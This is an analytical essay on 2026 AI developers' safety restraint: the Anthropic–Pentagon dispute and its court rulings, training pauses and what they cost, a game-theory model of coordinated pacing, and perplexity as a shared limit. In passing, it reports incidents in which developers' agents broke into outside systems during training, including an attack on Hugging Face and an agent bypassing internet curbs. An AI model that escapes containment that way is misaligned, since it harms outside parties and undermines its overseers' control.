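Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to stress the damage, because it was asking judges to lift the ban. It had an equally good reason to reassure customers a few days earlier, when *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Both statements could be true, since customers the ban does not cover may still leave out of fear. The finance chief's figure was a forecast, so the individual contracts are better evidence of what Anthropic had already lost.

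In the days after the refusal, Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts, Axios reported. It is unclear how much money this brought in, because many people who download an app never pay for it. The dispute does not seem to have deterred business customers in general, since Anthropic's share of them grew quickly in early 2026.

Some of Anthropic's losses came from a government sanction rather than from the market's response to its restraint. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the department was free to choose another vendor. If it had simply done that, Anthropic would have lost only its defence contracts. The financial companies that hesitated were reacting to the sanction and may have had no objection to the limits themselves.

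### What the courts decided

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also pointed out that officials were still discussing a collaboration on Anthropic's new Mythos model, which was inconsistent with their claim to fear sabotage. Their interest suggests that a developer can more easily maintain limits when buyers badly want its model.

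Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the first law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the second law does not require a supplier to have bad intentions, so a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon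 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), contractors that rely on Claude now risk breaching their contracts. A supplier's limits on use have become a reason for these contractors to choose another supplier.

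Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has overturned similar pro-executive rulings before.

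Anthropic's refusal may not have protected many people. Its limits were meant to protect Americans the government might watch and people in war zones. Whether those people are safer now depends on the terms OpenAI accepted. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics told Axios that its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

### Which safety measures a market can reward

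Buyers reward a safety measure most readily when they would suffer the harm themselves and can soon see the difference the measure makes. The table shows how this applies to five measures, with a rough judgement of the reward for each.

| Safety measure | Who suffers without it | When the buyer notices | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers | The adopter and its customers | Within weeks | Strong |
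| Protection of clients' data | The adopter and its clients | After a leak | Moderate |
| Refusal to help with weapons | Strangers | Perhaps never | Weak |
| Containment of agents during development | Other companies, as in the attack on Hugging Face | After a public accident | Weak |
| Limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons | People outside the contract | Seldom | Negative if the buyer wants those uses |

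Adopters have difficulty rewarding developers for preventing rare harms, even when the adopters bear those harms themselves. Suppose an adopter uses a model 100,000 times a year. If one answer in 100 is wrong, the adopter gets about 1,000 wrong answers a year and will soon notice if another model makes half as many errors. But if the model causes a serious accident once in a million uses, the adopter has about a 90% chance of seeing none in a year. With a model ten times as safe, the chance is about 99%. Most adopters would see no difference between the two models, so they have little reason to pay more for the safer one.

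Sharing records would help, because a thousand such adopters would together see about 100 accidents a year with the first model and 10 with the second. This can't work for an accident so severe that even the first one must be prevented.

Delayed harms pose a similar problem. If a tutoring chatbot slowly makes pupils worse at working alone, a school may not find out until years after choosing a supplier, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times.

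When the harm falls on outsiders, better information may not change what a buyer does, because the buyer loses nothing. Liability can change that if the victims can find out which product hurt them and prove it. If only one victim in ten wins full compensation, the firm pays for a tenth of the harm. In the simplified case with $\beta$ equal to 1, it then does about a third of the safety training it would do if it paid for all the harm.

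Some customers will reward a company for protecting other people, as the rush to download Claude suggests, but only if they hear about it. A public quarrel with the Pentagon made headlines, but hardly anyone outside a developer can see how well it contains its agents during training. Because customers respond to a developer's reputation for safety, announcing a safety measure may benefit the developer more than making the measure work.

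## What developers promised, what they held back in 2026 and what it cost them

People in the AI industry often cite Google as proof that caution loses markets. Google invented much of the technology behind LLMs and had a working chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it kept LaMDA largely in-house. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the race then caught Google "flat-footed", despite what should have been a head start of several years. Google later caught up and by some measures took the lead. Siegler suspects that internal politics and a lack of focus had more to do with its slips since then than caution did.

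### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The big developers publish policies on the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a more dangerous model. Some of these policies let a developer do less if its rivals do less. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

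The case for such clauses is strongest for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model refuses least, so once one developer has released a model without safeguards, another developer's safeguards protect fewer people. The case is much weaker for accidents during training, because a reckless rival doesn't make a developer's own accidents less likely.

These clauses also allow the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone. Suppose five developers each independently have a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 41%, and the others may then relax their own requirements. The clauses could in principle also deter a developer from going first, but only if it expects the others to follow quickly and end its advantage.

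In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development on its own if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter article. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another critical essay, reports that Anthropic replaced it with safety goals that the company calls ambitious but not binding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. Anthropic also turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

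Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that a developer that stops alone leaves the frontier to others.

Anthropic's revised policy, as quoted by Axios, still says it will delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This matches the model of a race between teams described earlier, in which the leader can take as much care as its lead allows. The promise therefore binds Anthropic least in a close race, when that model predicts the most danger. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and the promise lapses if any rival catches up, even a careful one, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has left out safeguards.

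Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long warned about unregulated AI, told Axios that the developers "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for creating those incentives by stalling regulation for years instead of pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law.

Other critics point to Anthropic's valuation, which was about $4 billion when the company made the promise and $380 billion in the month it dropped it. This is compatible with Kaplan's explanation, because fiercer competition and a higher valuation both make a pause more expensive. But rivals and the public can't rely much on a promise that a company keeps only while doing so costs it little.

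By June Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", as it recalls in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### What they held back

With or without a binding promise, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back several times in 2026.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
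| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some security tests and riskier training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Most other work with its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
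| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Until it can detect misuse better |

Several of these pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own agents got into outside computer systems during training or testing.

The first model to be delayed was Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April but released only to selected users, calling it too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group still gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. The delay may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice, because in June the Trump administration was still debating how the company should release its newer models.

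OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release stopped for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September.

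The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with software tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided the same week to hold back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations. OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October.

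Anthropic suspended certain pre-release security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Anthropic's later delay affected pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its general abilities from a large amount of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Alignment is how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic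 would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also postponed some releases while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed its own staff's full use of one advanced model, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It has also introduced a trial rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable.

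Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With margins that small, Anthropic could have argued that it had no significant lead and that its policy did not require a delay. It delayed anyway, so dropping the old promise did not end restraint, though the company can resume whenever it likes.

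### How much Anthropic really stopped

Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged in his notes that these will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Together they are a few percent of its staff of about 5,300, but may be a much larger share of the people who build new models. If the transferred employees stay in their new jobs after January, the move could slow Anthropic's progress for longer than the delay itself.

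Sales of existing products went on as usual. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for pacing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the dates. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November plan or will see the training begin. It still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That seems reasonable. The 14-day rule is harder to trust, since Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and does not say that anyone checks.

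The rule probably slows Anthropic's research only slightly. If a new model would make that research 10% faster than the previous model does, waiting 14 days to use it loses about a day and a half of progress. The loss would grow if each new model sped up research much more than the last, but so would the danger that the rule is meant to reduce.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed its own caution among the business risks it had to disclose to investors before it sold shares to the public. It wrote that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, NDTV reported.

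More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Wang and Soni (2026) read an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus and report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company described a continuous series of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

In that version Anthropic also predicted that the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It did not say how much it spends, though it had disclosed elsewhere that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

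A list of risks is weak evidence of what restraint costs. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The lawyers who help write a prospectus have every reason to include a danger that may never materialise, and no reason to estimate its size. Still, the warning shows that Anthropic considers the cost real enough to mention, which counts against the claim that safety always pays for itself.

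Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and that it played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. But the prospectus also disclosed that the company was already delaying its next model. Anthropic seems willing to delay by weeks on its own, but to want other developers to join it in any longer delay.

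Anthropic's finances make a short delay easier to bear. In mid-2026 it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the listing raised another $81 billion. The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share, so other shareholders can't outvote them. Those shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay employees in shares. The same six-week delay would be much more dangerous for a smaller developer with a few months' cash.

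### Four months without Mythos

In October Amodei wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reported. A month later he claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

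The delay gave rivals time to catch up, so the claim about the lead is plausible. But the revenue figures show no obvious loss. Anthropic was still holding Mythos back for most of the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by 145%. Growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, after the wait ended. Anthropic's share of American businesses that pay for AI also rose sharply early in the year.

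Anthropic's growth in the second quarter doesn't show that holding Mythos back helped sales, because the company might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale. Mowshowitz lists other explanations for the slower third quarter: customers disliked several of the Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and people may buy less in summer. Anthropic also struggled with complaints about how Fable stores users' data.

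Anthropic had other models to sell while it held back Mythos, as well as its popular coding tool. A developer that holds back its best model loses only the extra amount customers would have paid for it over its next best model. If customers would have paid $10 billion with Mythos available and pay $9 billion without it, the delay costs $1 billion. The cost rises when a rival offers something better than the older model, because customers then have a reason to leave.

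### OpenAI's pauses

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that focusing more on safety would mean giving something up but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". The company has an interest in saying so, because a sacrifice makes its support for restraint more convincing.

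The clearest sign of such a cost is who had the best model that autumn. Mowshowitz wrote after Anthropic's public filing that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model on offer and would remain so at least until OpenAI released its 6.2 models. Opus 5.5 came out before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the shelving didn't give Anthropic the lead, but may well have prolonged it. How much any extra time in the lead was worth depends on how many customers switched and on whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have been better than Opus 5.5, which nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

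By contrast, OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 had risen to $35 billion by early December, according to a report by The Information that Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* summarises in Hungarian. The same report said the company might spend $45 billion more cash than it took in that year, a shortfall about 80% larger than earlier forecast. The pauses could have added to that shortfall by leaving expensive computers underused, but so could buying more computing power for a growing number of customers.

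In September, after launching Astra, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan to save computing power for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of computing power loses less by delaying its next model, since it would have trouble serving the customers that the model attracted.

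OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing, but it is doubtful that this was a cost of restraint. The Los Angeles Times linked the decision to growing safety risks. Yeni Şafak, however, reported that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first, which would be a sensible reason to wait regardless of how safe its models were.

### A rough price for six weeks

No published results can yet show what Anthropic's training delay costs. The next model was due to begin pretraining in November and would have reached customers months later, so any lost sales will appear in 2027.

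A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much revenue a training delay could cost. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, up about 47% from the second. Suppose revenue kept growing at that rate, all of the growth came from new models, and a six-week delay in training postponed every later release by six weeks. Revenue would then run six weeks behind its original path, which would make it about 16% lower at any given time. In a quarter as large as the third, the loss would be about $2.7 billion. If new models caused only half of the growth, the loss would be about $1.4 billion.

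The true cost could be higher, because some customers may switch to a rival during the gap and not return. It could also be lower, because the experiments that continue may shorten later stages, and some customers may buy more of a safer model if it makes fewer mistakes. A theft of the weights might cost Anthropic much more than six weeks of growth, in which case a delay that made theft sufficiently less likely would pay for itself. For example, preventing a 10% chance of losing $30 billion would save $3 billion on average.

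When research moves faster, each week of delay means more lost progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Tech Trenches, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. At that speed, a six-week halt would lose as much progress as a 12-week halt used to, or an 8- to 18-week halt across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate does not cover less well-specified work, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful.

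Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker republishes other sites' articles, so its account needs confirmation. Even if the account is accurate, Anthropic's delay cannot have caused those releases, because Google must have trained the models well before the delay. The delay may instead give Google more time in the lead in 2027.

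### What a delay saves

Training is expensive, so delaying it might save a lot of money. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with 27% of that going to serve paying customers. The other 73%, or about $6.5 billion, paid for uses such as training, research and free users. That is roughly $250 million a week, so stopping all of it for six weeks would save about $1.5 billion.

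Anthropic will save far less than that, because it stopped only one training run. It has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers over several years, whatever happens to its business and even if it leaves some of the chips unused.

The delay mostly frees computing power, which Anthropic can use for safety research or for customers. A developer that is turning subscribers away could earn money from it immediately. A pause can therefore raise revenue for a few months and lower it afterwards, when the next model arrives late. Comparing the quarters just before and just after such a pause might make restraint look profitable.

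The saving also depends on what happens after the pause. If Anthropic trains the same model in January at the same price, it has only postponed the expense. It saves money permanently if the delay leads it to train fewer models, or if computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

### What investors made of it

Share prices could in principle show the cost of a delay long before revenue does, because they reflect the profits investors expect. Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Világgazdaság suggested that slower development might please shareholders, since the company could focus on earning money from its existing models.

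But the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy them. Investors had also known since 26 October, more than three weeks before the shares began trading, that Anthropic was delaying its next model by more than a month, so they had presumably taken most of the cost into account when they first bought. Amodei's announcement added details, such as the January date and the possibility of an extension, and proposed a law that would slow every frontier developer. Investors who expected such a law to limit Anthropic's rivals could have welcomed the announcement and still disliked the delay.

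Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak. Most of that decline came before the delay became public. Yeni Şafak attributes the decline to slower growth and cheap competition, particularly from models that anyone can download.

### Why the figures can't isolate restraint

The pauses were short, and their likely effects are small compared with everything else that was changing. If Anthropic's revenue had grown by 145% again in the third quarter, it would have reached about $28 billion instead of $17 billion. These two plausible results differ by $11 billion, so a loss of $2 billion or $3 billion from the pauses could easily go unnoticed.

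OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. Price cuts like these could also change a developer's revenue in a month when it paused, either by reducing what it earned per answer or by attracting more use.

The two companies also held back at around the same time. If both lose a month, neither falls behind the other, and sales may hardly change. A pause by only one of them could cost it much more. Comparing them with Google or a Chinese developer would help estimate the cost only if those companies were otherwise following similar trends, which is unlikely because each releases models on its own schedule and attracts different customers.

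The cost of a pause is also hard to measure when it follows an incident, because the public often hears about both at once. A bank that cancels its contract in September may be worried about agents breaking into outside systems, not annoyed at waiting for a new model. The pause might even have persuaded other customers to stay. A simple before-and-after comparison would count losses from both the incident and the pause as costs of restraint, although only the pause was a choice.

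Developers also choose when to hold back, and they have good reason to do it when they have least to lose, such as when they have a lead or need their computers for paying customers. Siegler mentions suspicions that the slowdown in August was really a way to control spending before the companies went public, or a result of running out of computing power. If there is some truth in this, part of the apparent restraint involved no sacrifice, because the companies would have slowed down anyway. The losses seen in 2026 would then understate what a developer would lose if it had to stop with a rival close behind and plenty of computers ready to train the next model.

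## When rivals can hold back together

A developer loses much less by pausing if its rivals pause too, because nobody pulls ahead. But each could then gain by quietly starting again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down together and keep to it without a government forcing them.

### A race without a finish

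Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability grows at that speed, so a firm that races for two years gains two units. Meanwhile, safety research and institutions improve, which raises the level of capability that people can handle safely. This safety threshold rises at a steady rate $g$, between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

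There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and $\beta$ how much it loses from its rival's. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance together.

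In most of the race models described earlier, each developer makes one choice and somebody wins. This race never ends, and each firm can respond to the other, so a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to do the same.

### Three levels of risk

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and the yearly risk of disaster above it is a constant $\lambda$. They can both race forever, or both advance only as fast as the threshold does, which is pacing. The value of each firm's future profits, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

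$$\text{racing} = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}, \qquad \text{pacing} = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)},$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the firms discount future profits.

With $r = 0.15$, $\alpha-\beta = 0.10$ and $g = 0.5$, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace. Pacing is worth 10. Racing is worth 14.3 if the risk is 2% a year, but only 7.7 if it is 8%. The two are worth the same at a risk of 5% a year, which cancels the extra growth from racing.

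These values show when the firms would jointly prefer to pace. Pacing lasts only if neither firm gains by breaking away, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this depends on two cut-offs. With constant risk, the lower cut-off is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, which is the 5% just described. The upper cut-off is $(1-g)\alpha$, which is 10% if $\alpha$ is 0.20 and $\beta$ is 0.10.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last |
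|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

At a risk of 2% a year, a firm can guarantee itself at least 14.3 by racing, whatever its rival does, because a slower rival only raises its profit. It has no reason to settle for 10. Both firms are better off racing, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The public may not be better off, because the yearly risk adds up to about 18% over ten years and the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

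At 8%, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Pacing can last because each firm expects that if it races, the other will too. But constant racing can also last. A firm level with a racing rival would lose money by slowing down without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on whichever firm is more advanced.

When the risk is above 10%, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Keeping to the threshold reduces its profit growth by 10 percentage points a year but avoids a bigger risk. The upper cut-off is lower if a firm's own progress matters less to its profits. With $\alpha$ at 0.12 and $\beta$ at 0.02, the cut-off is 6%, so constant racing could not last at a risk of 8% either.

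As long as each firm can see what the other is doing, two firms that start at the threshold can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth more to both of them than racing. This result is much more hopeful than those for one-off races. It also means an agreement does little when the firms themselves see only a small risk, however large the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the firms can advance faster without danger, and pacing is worth 14.3 instead of 10. The lower cut-off drops from 5% to 2%.

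### Starting late or with a lead

Firms already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up. During the pause their profits don't grow and the danger continues, because their existing models are still ahead of what is safe. At a risk of 8%, two evenly matched firms would pause for up to about 2.3 years. If the pause would have to be longer, they keep racing. So if safety falls too far behind, firms that would once have agreed to pace themselves no longer want to.

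If one firm is ahead, the other keeps racing until it catches up. The leader has to give up its lead to reach joint pacing, and if safety is far behind, the leader may prefer never to slow down.

### What secrecy does

Developers often keep a finished language model to themselves for a while. In another version of the theoretical model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival releases its work. A firm can then race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival never closes.

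With the numbers in the table, pacing at a risk of 8% can be sustained with a delay of up to about eight years. At a risk of 5.5%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about one year. These limits are long because profit growth, risk and discounting are all slow in the example. If all three ran ten times as fast, which may be closer to the AI industry, the limits would be about ten months and five weeks, respectively.

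This version probably understates the danger of secrecy, because in it a hidden model does no harm before its release. Real models can do harm earlier, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

The model also assumes that there are only two firms, that they agree on where the threshold is, and that staying below it is perfectly safe. Nobody can measure the real threshold, so two developers that both want to pace could honestly disagree about whether they had passed it.

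### What the 2026 proposals would fix

Rivals may fail to hold back together because at least one of them profits more from racing, because they don't trust each other to stop, or because they cannot check whether the others have stopped. Most of the proposals made in 2026 mainly address one of these problems.

| Proposal | Main problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Verification | Who should slow down, and when |
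| Evaluators inside each developer | Verification | What happens after a breach |
| A shared limit based on perplexity | Trust | Who measures it and who enforces it |
| A legal waiting period and power to block models | Payoffs | Developers in other countries |
| US–China dialogue | Trust | Any limit on speed |

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted governments to support tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). They also described an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*).

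The employees were asking for the ability to slow down later. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". He argues that if nobody prepares, it will be too late to coordinate or the only methods left will be much worse. The model supports his worry, since in the model firms that have gone too far past the threshold no longer agree to wait.

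In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Developers would pause only when there is evidence of danger, so the scheme would hold them back less than slowing down all the time. But it depends on tests that catch the danger early enough.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

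Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, and in particular nobody agreed to a limit.

In his November essay Amodei turned to legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

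- They would have to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit their models, and the authorities could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
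- The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities.

This would change payoffs as well as verification, because a company that broke the rules could lose the right to sell or even train its model. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. A legally required one would be several times longer, but it would delay all the companies it covered equally, so none would fall behind another.

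Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability isn't enough by itself.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

If developers are to stop at the same point, they need a way to tell where each of them is. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure called perplexity. It describes how well a model predicts text or computer code that it has not seen before. The model works through the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over $N$ tokens

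$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises.

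| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that OpenAI cannot name in advance |

He wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, they would move on to another limit.

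Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure. Developers keep getting more from the same computers, so a cap on computing power becomes looser every year. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, made this point, as quoted by Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A developer can also measure perplexity long before it releases a model, so a shared measure could reveal progress that rivals would otherwise see only months later.

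But the figures are hard to compare between companies. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, and the company warns that developers use different test data. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. An independent body could partly solve this by testing every model on the same secret text and counting errors per character instead of per token.

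A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made its progress in between mostly by training models further after pretraining and teaching them to reason. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's level of perplexity, they could still have built nearly everything that OpenAI released by late 2025. A developer that reached such a limit today could likewise use its computers for later stages of training.

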